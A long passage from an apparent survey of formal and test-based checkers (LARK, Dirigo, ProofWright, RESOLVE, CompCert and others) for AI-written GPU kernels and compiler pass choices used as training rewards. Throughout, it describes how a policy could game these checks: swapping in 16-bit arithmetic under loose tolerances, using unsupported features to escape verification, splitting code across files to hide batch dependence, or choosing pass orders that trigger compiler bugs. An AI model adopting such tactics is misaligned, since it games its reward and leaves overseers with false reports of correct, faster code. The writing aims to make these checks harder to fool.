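2. **A simpler structure.** An agent reorganizes the long list of instructions into loops and segments, and proves that the reorganized version does exactly the same as the original.
3. **The right result.** An agent proves that the reorganized version computes what the PyTorch program computes, using induction for the loops.

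As with Trivet, Lean rejects any faulty proof, but it does not check everything the proof depends on. The GPU model could be wrong, and so could the Lean version of the PyTorch program, which agents help write and the researchers only test. LARK also relies on published theory for the claim that race-free threads give the same result in any order, whereas Volta has a machine-checked proof of its version.

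Zhang and colleagues illustrate the race check with a matrix multiplication kernel of about 300 lines. Its threads repeatedly load a piece of each matrix into shared memory and multiply the pieces. Without a barrier at the end of each iteration, one thread can overwrite a piece with the next one while another thread is still reading it. The kernel may still pass every test, because the reads may always finish first on a given GPU. LARK can't prove this version race-free, and it reports two threads whose accesses to the same memory location conflict.

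### What LARK proved

Zhang and colleagues used the benchmark KernelCraft, which has 12 single operations at Level 1 and five combined operations, such as FlashAttention, at Level 2. The model GLM 5.3 proved 10 of the 12 Level 1 kernels in PTX, 10 in HIP (AMD's counterpart to CUDA), and nine in CUDA. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna each proved only three in each language. Opus 5.5 proved all five Level 2 kernels, while GLM 5.3 proved one.

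None of the unproved kernels turned out to be wrong. The agents ran out of attempts or money, so these kernels would count as inconclusive in a reward. If a stronger model wrote the proofs, a policy would earn more reward for the same kernels. To test whether LARK would accept incorrect kernels, the researchers put a single error into each of 42 copies of correct kernels, and LARK rejected them all.

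The researchers also tried LARK on ten kernels from open-source libraries, including vLLM and SGLang, which many companies use to run language models. It verified nine, but the researchers had first adapted the code, and in nine of the ten kernels at least one change altered what the code does. Some changes were small, such as reading a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one. In one kernel, they removed the step that unpacks 4-bit weights. The proofs apply to the adapted versions, so the original code could still contain errors.

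The tenth kernel, a softmax from the training library llm.c, has a race. In its last pass, a thread can read an output value while another thread is writing it. The reading thread then discards the value, so the race doesn't affect the result and comparing outputs wouldn't reveal it. LARK rejects every race, even harmless ones like this. A one-line change removed the race, and LARK then verified the kernel. If the reward had included LARK, the original kernel would have scored zero despite its correct output.

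LARK can pass a kernel that writes the right result but also overwrites unrelated memory, because its model of the GPU has unlimited memory and its theorem covers only the memory set aside for the output. Vectorized code that lacks a final loop for leftover elements can cause this error. Volta does check for accesses outside an array, so running both tools would help where both apply.

### Checking one output for every input

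Biberstein and colleagues built Dirigo, a tool that compares a single output location for all possible inputs, whereas an ordinary test compares all the outputs for a single input. They expected this to work well because an error triggered only by a rare input often affects nearly every output location.

One of Sakana's kernels has a bug that KernelBench's random tests miss but Dirigo can catch. The kernel adds up a column of numbers by combining 64 partial sums, but a loop stops one step early and leaves out half of them. The next operation, GELU, turns strongly negative numbers into almost zero. With KernelBench's random inputs, both the full sum and the half sum are strongly negative, so the final outputs barely differ. Biberstein and colleagues simulated 400,000 output locations and found a maximum difference of 0.0005, well within KernelBench's tolerance of 0.01. Dirigo's formula for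 the correct sum has 64 terms and its formula for the kernel's sum has 32, and Z3 can find an input that makes the difference large.

To build these formulas, Dirigo treats the thread's number as a symbol, so one symbolic thread represents millions of real ones. It splits this thread only where the code treats some threads differently, which is rare enough that the median kernel needs three symbolic threads. Dirigo then traces the chosen output back to the inputs through every kernel and PyTorch operation. It can therefore check programs that combine several operations in one kernel, which Volta cannot. Like Volta, it requires fixed sizes and branches that don't depend on the data, and it ignores rounding.

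For the 6,988 kernels, Dirigo gave these verdicts:

| Verdict | Kernels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Error found | 600 | 9% |
| No error in the locations checked (at least five) | 3,341 | 48% |
| Out of time | 1,175 | 17% |
| Unsupported | 1,872 | 27% |

Dirigo found errors in 15% of the kernels it could assess. The true share might be higher, because Dirigo reports a wrong computation only after reproducing the error on the real program, and it couldn't confirm 221 other apparent differences. But Sakana's collection contains many near-duplicates, so the same mistake may count several times. The 600 faulty kernels come from 68 of the benchmark's 100 tasks.

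Of the 226 wrong computations, 218 showed up at the first location Dirigo tried. Checking a few locations is therefore very effective on this collection, and Dirigo reported 97.3% of all the errors within two minutes. But checking a few locations doesn't prove a kernel correct. One error affected only about 0.1% of the locations, and Dirigo found it after 1,289 attempts. Biberstein and colleagues proved every location correct for 1,646 kernels, but they estimate that proving this for some of the others would take years.

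The models behind Sakana's kernels were never trained against Dirigo. If a policy were trained against it, errors at only a few locations would be most likely to escape detection and earn a reward, so errors might become less evenly spread.

### Annotations and simplified programs

*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to annotate CUDA code for VerCors, a verifier for parallel programs. The annotations state which memory locations each thread may use. A thread needs full permission to write to a location and partial permission to read it, and the threads' permissions for a location can never add up to more than one full permission. VerCors therefore rejects any kernel in which one thread could write to a location that another is using.

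ProofWright proved that 74 of 100 kernels for KernelBench's Level 1 tasks had no races or invalid memory accesses, taking about three minutes per kernel on average. It proved only 14 of them equivalent to the PyTorch program. In all 14, each thread computes exactly one output, so these kernels have none of the cooperation between threads that makes GPU code hard to check.

These proofs can cover many input sizes at once. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a kernel with a race that occurs only when the input length isn't a multiple of four. The kernel passed repeated tests, and Compute Sanitizer didn't find the race. The race is a real violation, but it is unlikely to cause harm because, in the code they print, it also requires blocks of only one or two threads, and the colliding threads write the same value.

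A more serious weakness of the equivalence proofs is that a language model converts the mathematical specification into VerCors annotations, and people have to check that conversion by hand. One printed example is ReLU, which returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The specification correctly defines it as (x + |x|) / 2, but the annotation and the kernel both have x + |x| / 2, which gives 3 instead of 2 when x is 2. This may be a printing error, but VerCors would accept that kernel because it matches the annotation.

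*RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check kernels that use hardware features no verifier supports. A kernel is first run many times with some of its threads delayed, and it fails if the output changes by a single bit. Agents then rewrite the candidate and the reference with as little parallelism as possible and translate both into Kuiper, a language for verified GPU code. Each new version must reproduce the original's output exactly on the test inputs. Finally, the agents prove that the two Kuiper programs compute the same function.

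Vedadi Gargary and colleagues started with 100 kernels that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimized and that had passed KernelBench's tests. Fifteen gave exactly the same output as the reference in every test, so the researchers accepted them without a proof. Two were empty and computed nothing. The researchers ran the whole process on 14 of the others, which took a median of 143 minutes and produced 11 proofs and three inconclusive verdicts. The method also worked on three fast kernels, written in three different GPU languages, that merge several steps of a language model.

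The race test is less reliable than a proof. It caught 92 of the 143 synchronization errors that the researchers planted. Of the 51 it missed, 3 were in code that never runs, 28 didn't change the final output, and 20 were inside a single warp, where the tool can't alter the order of the threads.

RESOLVE also depends on tests to connect the original kernel to the program in the proof. If a candidate is wrong on an input that no test covers, the agent's simplified version could be right on that input and still match the candidate on every test, so the proof would succeed. RESOLVE can still catch errors that a numerical tolerance hides, because the simplified version has to match the candidate bit for bit. The kernel that dropped half of its partial sums would probably fail for this reason.

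### Filters rather than rewards

All five papers apply their checkers to finished kernels, and none reports using one as a reward in reinforcement learning. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest using ProofWright as a late filter for promising candidates that have already passed ordinary tests. LARK, by Zhang and colleagues, can return its diagnosis to the agent that wrote the kernel, and Vedadi Gargary and colleagues used their race test to help agents repair faulty kernels. In both cases the feedback helps a model revise its code but doesn't change its weights. Evidence on how a policy adapts to a checker therefore comes from work on LLVM code and SQL queries.

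Dirigo and Volta are probably the easiest to use in a reward, because they usually take minutes and need no language model. LARK cost about $73 per proved kernel with GLM 5.3 on Level 1, so it makes more sense for a kernel that someone is about to deploy than for every rollout.

Undecided cases would be a problem even with a fast checker. Dirigo gave no verdict on 44% of Sakana's kernels, partly because it doesn't support barriers within a warp, which many fast and correct kernels use. As with Alive2 and VeriEQL, a policy could learn either to avoid the unsupported feature or to use it to escape checking, depending on how the reward treats undecided candidates.

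## Floating-point rounding and the meaning of "same result"

Volta, LARK and Dirigo treat the numbers in a GPU kernel as exact. Real hardware rounds after almost every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. The 32-bit floating-point format has 24 significant bits, so just above 16,777,216 (2²⁴) it can represent only every second whole number. Adding 16,777,216, 1 and 1 from left to right first gives 16,777,217. The format cannot represent that number, so it is rounded to 16,777,216. The second 1 is lost to rounding in the same way, and the total is 16,777,216. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and then the correct total, 16,777,218.

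Fast kernels usually change the order of arithmetic operations. A simple program adds a list of numbers one at a time, while a GPU kernel splits the list among its threads and combines their partial sums. Driscoll and colleagues write that optimized kernels therefore almost never match the reference bit for bit. A checker that required identical bits would reject most useful numerical optimizations, but any weaker requirement also accepts some programs that a designer may not want.

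### Four definitions

Suppose the reference program adds 4,096 32-bit numbers one at a time, and two candidate programs are meant to run faster. The *reordered sum* adds the numbers in pairs, then adds those totals in pairs, and so on, all in 32 bits. This is a legitimate optimization that lets many of the additions run at once. The *16-bit sum* converts the numbers to 16 bits, adds them one at a time and converts the total back to 32 bits. Lin and colleagues found this kind of exploit more often than any other in SOL-ExecBench. Lower precision saves time, but the usual 16-bit format has only 11 significant bits and can't go above 65,504. If all 4,096 numbers are 1, the 16-bit sum gets stuck at 2,048, because 2,049 rounds back down.

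The strictest definition of "same" requires identical output bits for every input, which rules out both candidates. It still allows rewrites that don't change the arithmetic behind each output, such as moving data through faster memory.

Most harnesses instead compare outputs on test inputs and allow a small difference. A common rule accepts an output y against the reference value y₀ if

|y − y₀| ≤ a + r × |y₀|

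where a is the absolute tolerance and r the relative one. For most problems in SOL-ExecBench, Lin and colleagues ran the reference repeatedly on random inputs to find the absolute tolerance it needed, then added a 25% margin. The reordered sum normally passes such a test. The 16-bit sum may or may not, depending on the tolerance and the inputs. Rounding a number between 1 and 2 to 16 bits changes it by at most 0.0005, a twentieth of KernelBench's tolerance of 0.01.

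Tolerances can also add up. If an agent improves a kernel over ten rounds and each version only has to match the previous one, the last version can be ten tolerances away from the original. SOL-ExecBench avoids this by comparing every candidate with the same reference program.

Under a third definition, equality over the real numbers, two programs are equivalent if they would give the same results without rounding. The reordered sum passes for every input. The 16-bit sum also passes if the checker treats conversions between formats as exact.

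The fourth definition uses a proved limit on the rounding error. Rounding changes the result of each 32-bit addition by at most one part in 2²⁴. In the reference program, a number passes through up to 4,095 additions, so the total error is at most about 4,095 / 2²⁴, or 0.024%, of the sum of the numbers' absolute values. In the reordered sum, each number passes through only 12 additions, which lowers the limit to 0.00007%. In the 16-bit sum, rounding can change each addition by one part in 2¹¹, so the limit is about 200%. A rule that a candidate's limit must not exceed the reference's would therefore accept the reordered sum and reject the 16-bit one.

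This looks like the best definition, but it is hard to use for whole kernels. The limit is proportional to the absolute values of the numbers, so it is too loose to be useful when large positive and negative numbers cancel. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 instead of 1. Driscoll and colleagues argue that worst-case limits offer little insight into GPU optimizations, because contrived inputs can make the error from reordering huge.

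The table compares the four definitions. Its last column adds a kernel that omits clipping, the step that should limit values to a fixed range.

| Definition of "same" | Reordered 32-bit sum | 16-bit sum, converted back | Missing clipping step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical bits for every input | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Within a tolerance on tests | Accepted | Depends on tolerance and inputs | Accepted if the tests rarely need clipping |
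| Equal over the real numbers | Accepted | Accepted if conversions count as exact | Rejected |
| Proved limit on rounding error | Accepted | Rejected if the limit is tight enough | Rejected |

### Why proofs over the reals accept 16-bit arithmetic

Volta and LARK would both accept the 16-bit sum. Neither team reports trying this exploit, but the result follows from how the tools represent numbers.

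In Volta, converting between formats doesn't change an output's formula, so the 16-bit sum has the same formula as the reference, x₁ + x₂ + … + x₄₀₉₆.

In LARK, Zhang and colleagues give each number a type, so a kernel that stored a 16-bit result where the task expects 32 bits would fail. But the model treats numbers of both types as exact real values, so converting the result back to 32 bits corrects the type and leaves no rounding error in the model. LARK's example, a matrix multiplication, converts its 32-bit totals to 16 bits at the end, but under the theorem the output is still exactly the product of the two matrices. LARK also treats TF32, a reduced-precision format with 11 significant bits, as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and the GPU's approximate exponential instruction as exact.

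Driscoll and colleagues ignore rounding deliberately. They point out that developers and compilers already treat tensor values as real numbers when they optimize, and that a checker faithful to hardware rounding would probably reject many aggressively optimized kernels. But the reordered sum and the 16-bit sum differ from the reference only in rounding, so a definition that ignores rounding can't distinguish between the two sums.

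A designer could add a rule that rejects any conversion to a narrower format than the task uses. The rule would also need to list instructions that lower precision internally, such as TF32 multiplication. But this rule might be too strict. Lin and colleagues allow lower precision when the input and output types match and the result meets a tight tolerance, because some problems don't need all 32 bits. Whether the 16-bit sum counts as reward hacking therefore depends partly on the task's rules.

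Proofs over the reals also do not cover overflow, which can make a kernel fail completely. FlashAttention's softmax subtracts the largest input before computing exponentials so that none of them exceeds 1. Volta proves that this version is equivalent to the one without the subtraction. A policy given the safer version as its reference could therefore remove the subtraction to save time and still pass the equivalence check. But with an input of 100, the kernel would have to compute e¹⁰⁰, which is too large for a 32-bit float and becomes infinity. The kernel would then divide infinity by infinity, which gives NaN ("not a number"). Tests with small random inputs would also miss this failure.

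### Wrong formulas that pass a tolerance test

Zhang and colleagues check rounding with an ordinary GPU test rather than the proof, and they report the test's tolerance alongside the theorem. The proof is still needed because a tolerance test alone can accept a wrong formula.

Driscoll and colleagues give the example of an optimization that omits a clipping operation. The kernel's outputs may look acceptable on some test inputs even though the omission makes the whole model less accurate. Suppose the kernel should clip values to between −6 and 6, and the test values follow a standard normal distribution. Only about two values in a billion fall outside that range, so the tests would rarely include a value that needs clipping.

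A tolerance can hide the removal of an operation that every test uses. Some normalization kernels divide each number in a row by √(m + 0.00001), where m is the mean of the squared numbers and the small constant prevents division by zero. If m is about 1, leaving out the constant changes the result by only 0.0005%, which most tolerances would allow. But without the constant, a row of zeros gives NaN instead of zeros.

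A tighter tolerance helps, but it must still allow for legitimate rounding differences. The Sakana kernel that dropped half of its partial sums had an error at most about as large as rounding a number near 1 to 16 bits can cause, so a tolerance loose enough for 16-bit arithmetic could also let that kernel pass. A proof over the reals would reject it, along with the kernels that omit the clipping step or the constant, because all three compute a different formula from the reference.

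### Proofs about rounded numbers

Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, used the strictest definition of "same result". Their agents wrote CUDA kernels for 30 KernelBench problems and tried to prove in Lean that each kernel gives exactly the 32-bit values required by a specification derived from the PyTorch program. The agents also had to prove in VerCors, the verifier ProofWright uses, that each kernel has no races or invalid memory accesses.

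Fixed translators convert both programs to Lean, so the result doesn't depend on a language model's reading of the code. They turn the kernel into a sequential program, which is valid only if the kernel has no races. An SMT solver then tries to prove that every output matches. If the solver fails, an agent continues the proof or reports why the kernel is wrong, and the model can write a new kernel. The model can make up to five valid attempts at each problem.

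Exponentials are difficult because the floating-point standard doesn't require one particular rounding for them. Browne and colleagues treat the exponential as an unknown function, much as STOKE treats 64-bit multiplication. The proof succeeds if both programs apply that function to the same number and do the same arithmetic with the result. One kernel failed because it used CUDA's fast approximate exponential, which counts as a different function.

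With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the agents proved the floating-point results correct for all 30 problems, memory safety for 23, and both properties for 22. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, they proved correctness for 18, memory safety for 23, and both for 11. For Opus 5, the main difficulty was memory safety, especially in matrix multiplications. One of its kernels was safe from the start, but VerCors accepted it only after the model stated the array sizes.

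The Lean proofs exposed differences that ordinary tests would probably miss. One kernel by Opus 5 computed ReLU by returning 0 if y < 0 and y otherwise. That is correct for real numbers, but floating-point arithmetic has a negative zero, −0.0, which is not less than 0, so the kernel returned −0.0 where the specification requires +0.0. A later version tested y ≤ 0 instead and was correct for every input, but the system still couldn't prove it.

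GPT-5.6 Terra's softmax failed in all five attempts because it found the maximum with a CUDA function that ignores NaN, whereas the specification propagates NaN. This difference matters more than the sign of a zero, because a kernel that drops a NaN can hide an error from an earlier step.

For matrix multiplication, the specification includes the order of the additions, so the method would reject the reordered sum as well as the 16-bit one. A policy could still make the code faster by using memory better, as long as it keeps the additions for each output in the original order. Browne and colleagues did not try to write fast kernels, so it is unknown how much faster the code could get.

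The guarantee also has gaps. The translator handles only a small part of CUDA, and the researchers chose problems within that part. The guarantee depends on the translator and the SMT solver being correct. It also depends on both sides using the same routine for the exponential, which may not hold across different hardware. PyTorch's own matrix multiplication on a GPU may add in a different order from the specification, so a proved kernel can still differ from PyTorch in the last bits. NVIDIA's compiler can change those bits too, since by default it merges a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds only once.

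### Batch invariance

Some applications need bitwise reproducible output but don't need it to match a particular reference. A system that serves a language model groups requests from different users into constantly changing batches. A kernel is *batch-invariant* if its output for a request is bit-for-bit identical whatever else is in the batch. Without this property, the same prompt can produce different text even when random sampling is turned off. Numerical results can also differ between the program that generates rollouts in reinforcement learning and the one that trains on them.

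In *God Does Not Play Dice*, Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) examined 131 published kernels written by AI agents. Batching was relevant to 83 of them, and 19 of those (23%) were not batch-invariant. One attention kernel splits a long sum into parts and chooses the number of parts from the batch size to keep the GPU busy. With long sequences, it uses 64 parts for a single request but nine for a batch of eight. Changing the number of parts changes the order of the additions, which can change the rounded result. A proof over the reals would accept this kernel, and so would most tolerance tests.

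Bao and colleagues built BIEvolve, which adds two checks to existing kernel-writing agents. The first analyses the source code and rejects a kernel if the batch size affects certain choices, such as the number of parts in a sum. The second runs the same request in several batches and compares the output bits. If a kernel fails, the agent receives an explanation and can revise the kernel. The harness measures speed only after a kernel has passed both checks and the usual correctness test.

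With three different agent systems, BIEvolve raised the share of batch-invariant kernels from 67.6% to 91.9%. The average speedup over the reference programs fell from 28.9 to 26.5 times, so the agents kept about 92% of it. On tasks where the original kernel had not been batch-invariant, they kept 86% of the speedup. Some of the loss probably comes from differences between searches rather than from the batch-invariance requirement, because the agents kept only 96% even on tasks where the original kernel showed no violation.

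This performance loss is small because a batch-invariant kernel can add numbers in any order, as long as the order never depends on the batch. The reordered sum is therefore batch-invariant, but so is the 16-bit sum, since its errors are the same every time.

BIEvolve also doesn't prove batch invariance. In a test on 200 kernels, it detected 92% of the confirmed violations and wrongly rejected 2% of the kernels without one. The source analysis alone found 83% of the violations, and the test runs alone found 55%. The source analysis has limited ability to follow a calculation across several files. A policy trained against BIEvolve could therefore learn to hide a dependence on batch size by splitting the calculation across files, which would leave only the test runs to catch it.

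## Verified compilers and proved transformations

The methods described so far let the policy write any code, then check the result. Alternatively, the policy can be limited to a list of transformations, each with a proof that its output refines its input for every input program. If B refines A and C refines B, then C refines A, so any sequence of proved transformations produces a correct program.

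In the reward r = c × f(s), c is then always 1. Training needs no solver, so there are no inconclusive verdicts to handle. A group of rollouts also can't score zero because every candidate is wrong, which was a problem for LLM-VeriOpt's first model. Since the policy only picks items from a list, it can't write code that tampers with the timer.

### CompCert's theorem

The best-known collection of proved transformations is CompCert, an optimizing compiler for C. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, states its correctness theorem for all programs S and C and every behaviour B that isn't an error:

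if Comp(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B, then C ⇓ B

The first condition means that the compiler turns the source program S into the code C without reporting a problem. S ⇓ B means that running S produces behaviour B, which is the program's input and output and whether it terminates. If S makes an error, such as reading outside an array, the theorem gives no guarantee about C.

CompCert defines some behaviors that the C standard leaves undefined. For example, it gives signed overflow a definite result, so it can't replace `x * 2 / 2` with `x`, although other C compilers may. The compiled code loses some speed, but a policy has fewer undefined cases to exploit.

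CompCert's correctness theorem would hold for a compiler that rejected every program. It would also hold for one that made every program ten times slower, because the theorem covers only observable behaviour, which, according to CompCert's manual, excludes execution time and memory use.

CompCert works in 15 passes, each with its own proof. Most of these proofs use simulation relations like the ones in Necula's validator. The validator has to find a new relation for each pair of programs, whereas a CompCert proof covers every program the pass could receive. The first version took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq. Of those lines, 14% define the compiler's algorithms, 76% are proofs of correctness, and the rest define what programs in each language mean.

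CompCert's correctness theorem covers the steps after parsing and type-checking, but not the ordinary assembler and linker that produce the executable. It applies only to whole programs compiled with CompCert, so it no longer holds if the program links in a library built with GCC.

### What random testing found

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs without undefined behaviour. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. For example, one version of GCC miscompiled a comparison of 1 with 255, so that the program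 treated 1 as larger.

CompCert had bugs too, but only in parts the proofs did not cover. Six were in the unverified front end. One of them made the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)` evaluate to false, although it is always true. Two others came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which allowed instructions to contain a number too large for its 16-bit field. The proof was valid, but it relied on this incorrect model. The assembler rejected the faulty instructions, so these two bugs did not lead to wrong programs.

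Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six CPU-years and found no bugs in its optimization passes, where all the other compilers they tested had some. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reviews the bugs found since then and reports none in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage, which expands and prints the assembly instructions.

CakeML, a verified compiler for a language in the ML family, closes some of these gaps. Its proof, written in the proof assistant HOL4, covers compilation from parsing to machine code, so the compiler doesn't rely on an outside assembler. Its developers also ran the compiler on its own source inside HOL4, which gave them a theorem about the compiler's executable. CompCert's executable depends on unverified tools that translate it from Rocq to OCaml and then to machine code. But few performance-critical programs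 are written in the functional language that CakeML compiles, so it is less relevant to the code that policies usually optimize.

### How fast the compiled code runs

Leroy compared CompCert with GCC 4.0.1 on a small set of programs. CompCert's code was more than twice as fast as GCC's unoptimized code, 7% slower than GCC's at optimization level 1 and 12% slower at level 2.

The gap has since grown. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared CompCert 3.17 with GCC 15.2 at level 2. On 29 small programs, CompCert's code took about 26% longer on average than GCC's. On larger programs, the difference ranged from 1% for the database SQLite to a factor of 2.2 for a simulation of particle transport, though these programs were timed only once.

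The standard version of CompCert has no loop optimizations, which matter most in numerical code, but they can be added with proofs. *Optimizations and security in the CompCert verified compiler* (Monniaux, 2023), a set of slides, describes an extended version that unrolls loops and removes more repeated calculations. On one ARM processor, these two changes cut the number of clock cycles by 16% on average. The extended compiler's code still needed 10% more cycles than GCC's, ranging from 23% fewer to 87% more on individual programs.

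### Verified validators

Some optimizations, such as register allocation, are hard to prove correct, but their results are easy to check. A processor has only a few registers, its fastest storage, so the compiler has to decide which values go there and which go to slower memory. Two values that the program needs at the same time must not share a place. Finding a good allocation is a difficult search problem, but checking one only requires confirming that no such pair shares a place.

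CompCert therefore leaves the search to unverified code and checks the result with a *verified validator*, a checker with its own machine-checked proof. If Validate(S, C) returns true, C preserves the behaviour of S. If it returns false, compilation stops. Leroy points out that an unverified compiler combined with a verified validator gives the same guarantee as a verified compiler. The proof removes a weakness of ordinary translation validation, in which a bug in a validator such as Alive2 can make it accept wrong code.

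The search code can change without a new proof because the validator checks each result. When Wang and colleagues moved CompCert from Rocq to Lean, AI agents wrote a new register allocator of about 1,600 lines without proving anything about it. A reinforcement-learning policy could replace the allocator in the same way. It could propose any allocation, and a wrong one would score zero.

### Choosing the order of compiler passes

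Most policies with restricted choices use ordinary compilers instead of verified ones. A compiler such as LLVM has more than a hundred optimization passes, and the best order differs from program to program. One pass may create or destroy an opportunity for another. *Large Language Models for Compiler Optimization* (2023) puts the number of possible lists of up to nine passes at around 10¹⁸.

*CompilerGym* (Cummins, Wasti and colleagues, 2021) turned this problem into a standard environment for reinforcement learning. At each step the policy picks one of 124 LLVM passes, and the reward is the resulting change in code size or running time. After an hour of search per program, a set of 23 benchmark programs ran 9% faster than with LLVM's standard -O3 setting. Random search achieved 8%, so most of the gain came from trying many pass orders on each program rather than from the search method.

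A trained policy is meant to make that search unnecessary, but early policies did not transfer well. Cummins and colleagues trained four algorithms to reduce code size on random programs from Csmith. The best one beat -Oz, LLVM's setting for reducing code size, by a factor of 1.245 on new Csmith programs. It did worse than -Oz on 11 of the 13 other collections, which included the Linux kernel and code from GitHub.

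*Compiler-R1* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) got better results with a language model. The policy receives 56 statistics about a program, such as counts of instruction types, proposes a list of passes, and calls a tool that measures the result. If the list is no better than -Oz, the policy can call a second tool that searches for a better one. A 7-billion-parameter model, trained first to imitate 800 examples and then with GRPO, produced code with 8.46% fewer instructions than -Oz on average, in 26 seconds per program. OpenTuner, a conventional search program, achieved a 6.09% reduction in 200 seconds.

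Some of that 8.46% may come from the search tool rather than from what the policy learned. The figure measures the reduction in LLVM intermediate representation instructions, not the gain in speed. Like LLM-VeriOpt's latency estimate, it doesn't account for how often a loop runs.

### When the reward favours a compiler bug

*Large Language Models for Compiler Optimization* argues that a model that only chooses compiler passes avoids the problem of correctness, because the compiler does the rewriting. This would be true if every pass were correct in every order, but LLVM's developers test their passes without proving them correct, and Alive2 found dozens of bugs in them.

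Unusual pass orders make compiler bugs easier to reach, because LLVM's developers mostly test the standard orders while a policy tries thousands of others. *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (Ni and Li, 2025) describes a program that should return 0 but returns 143 when LLVM optimizes it. The fault is in InstCombine, the pass that LLM-VeriOpt's policy was meant to outperform, but it appears only after another pass has copied one function's code into another.

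Pan and colleagues' reward has no term for correctness. It adds a fixed amount for following the required format to a multiple of

(instructions before − instructions after) / instructions before

Suppose a program has 1,000 instructions and the best correct order of compiler passes leaves 600, for a score of 0.4. If another order triggers a compiler bug that deletes a necessary loop and leaves 300 instructions, it scores 0.7. GRPO would then reinforce the order that breaks the program. The policy would not have to write any wrong code, and the reward would not reveal the error.

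There seems to be no published case of a policy learning to do this. The closest reports are of crashes and unstable output. Cummins and colleagues removed one LLVM pass from their environment because it sorted parts of the program by memory address, so its output could change from run to run. *Improving OpenCL Performance by Specializing Compiler Phase Selection and Ordering* (2018) describes a search for good pass orders that did not train a policy, and reports compiler crashes and compiled kernels that never finished. It also says that untested orders are more likely to produce wrong results. *Meta Large Language Model Compiler* (2024) describes a filter that Meta's developers built for pass lists that break programs.

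Miscompilations may be rare. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) took programs written for systems that prove cryptographically that a computation ran correctly, and compiled them with and without fixes for known compiler bugs. In 94% of cases, the fix made no difference to the result. But a search for the smallest or fastest code would favour any bug that deletes work, and these programs did not come from such a search. The lack of recorded cases is also weak evidence that miscompilations are rare when the reward doesn't check for them. CompilerGym can compare a compiled program's output with a reference, but only for programs it can run.

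Replacing LLVM's passes with CompCert's would remove this risk for the verified part of the compiler. A policy couldn't reorder all 15 CompCert passes, because many translate from one language to the next, but it could reorder or repeat the optimizations that work within a single language.

### Equality saturation

Pass ordering is difficult partly because each pass overwrites the program it receives. Suppose the program computes x * 2 + x * 3, and the compiler has two rules:

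1. Replace x * 2 with x << 1, which shifts the bits of x one place to the left and is usually cheaper.
2. Replace x * b + x * c with x * (b + c).

Applying the first rule gives (x << 1) + x * 3. The second rule no longer matches, so the compiler misses x * 5, which needs only one operation.

*Equality saturation* avoids this by adding new forms without deleting old ones. It stores them in an *e-graph*, which groups expressions that are equal. Here x * 2 and x << 1 go into one group, and the whole sum goes into another with x * 5. Larger expressions refer to groups rather than particular forms, so the graph stays compact. If a program has 20 independent places with two forms each, 40 entries represent more than a million versions. When the rules produce nothing new, or time runs out, the compiler picks the version with the best estimated performance.

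If every rule is correct, every version in the graph is correct too, but a single wrong rule can make many versions wrong. For example, replacing x * 2 / 2 with x is wrong when integers wrap around. This rule would put two unequal expressions in the same group, and every larger expression that uses the group could then be wrong too.

Real programs can also make the graph too large to handle. *PRISM* (Abdollahi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of ROVER and ASPEN, two tools that use equality saturation to improve chip designs, and adds that the results depend heavily on the set of rules. A policy could help by choosing which rules to apply before the graph grows too large. ASPEN lets a language model guide the rules themselves, but *POET* (Ping, Li and colleagues, 2026) objects that ASPEN's simplified equivalence check can't fully guarantee that the resulting designs are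 equivalent. If a policy can add unproved rules, its choices are no longer guaranteed to be safe.

### Speedups outside the rules

Some speedups can't be produced by a fixed set of rules. The clearest example is replacing insertion sort with merge sort, since a series of small local changes is unlikely to turn one into the other. Another is the shortcut for short sequences in Luo and colleagues' top-2,048 kernel, which is correct only because of what the whole kernel is for. Fixed rules can fall short even on small functions. LLM-VeriOpt's policy, which could write any code, beat InstCombine's handwritten rules on a fifth of the test functions.

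Proved rules also have to preserve everything the theorem covers. CompCert's theorem covers every digit a program prints, and reordering a floating-point sum can change those digits, so a proved pass can't use this optimization, which most fast numerical kernels rely on. CompCert compiles sequential C for CPUs and has no proved transformations for GPU kernels, where most of the documented reward hacking took place.

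Anyone can add a transformation to the set of rules once it has a proof, and writing such proofs has become much faster. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how Claude Code proved the correctness of a pass of CertiCoq, a compiler for programs written in Rocq. The proof has about 7,800 lines and took about 96 hours. Human experts had needed several months to write the proof that served as its template, which covers a closely related pass. The new proof covers only programs that terminate. Claude Code showed with a counterexample that the template's method for programs that run forever doesn't work for this pass.

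Wang and colleagues went a step further and let agents decide what to add. They gave three models 24 hours each to make CompCert's output faster, once in the original Rocq version and once in the Lean version. The agents had to keep the correctness theorem intact. The table shows how much less time the 29 small programs needed than with the original CompCert:

| Model | Rocq version | Lean version | New proved passes in Lean |
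|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.3% | 11.7% | 3 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.8% | 5.0% | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0 |

DeepSeek and Kimi only changed how the compiler uses its existing passes, for example when it copies a function into its caller. GPT-6 Astra also added loop unrolling, instruction scheduling and *path splitting*, which duplicates code after a branch so that the compiler can optimize each copy for its own case. With these, it closed more than half the gap to GCC on the small programs. The comparison is rough, because each model had one attempt per version and tuned its changes on the same programs used for the final score. The improved compiler took about twice as long as the original to compile a program.

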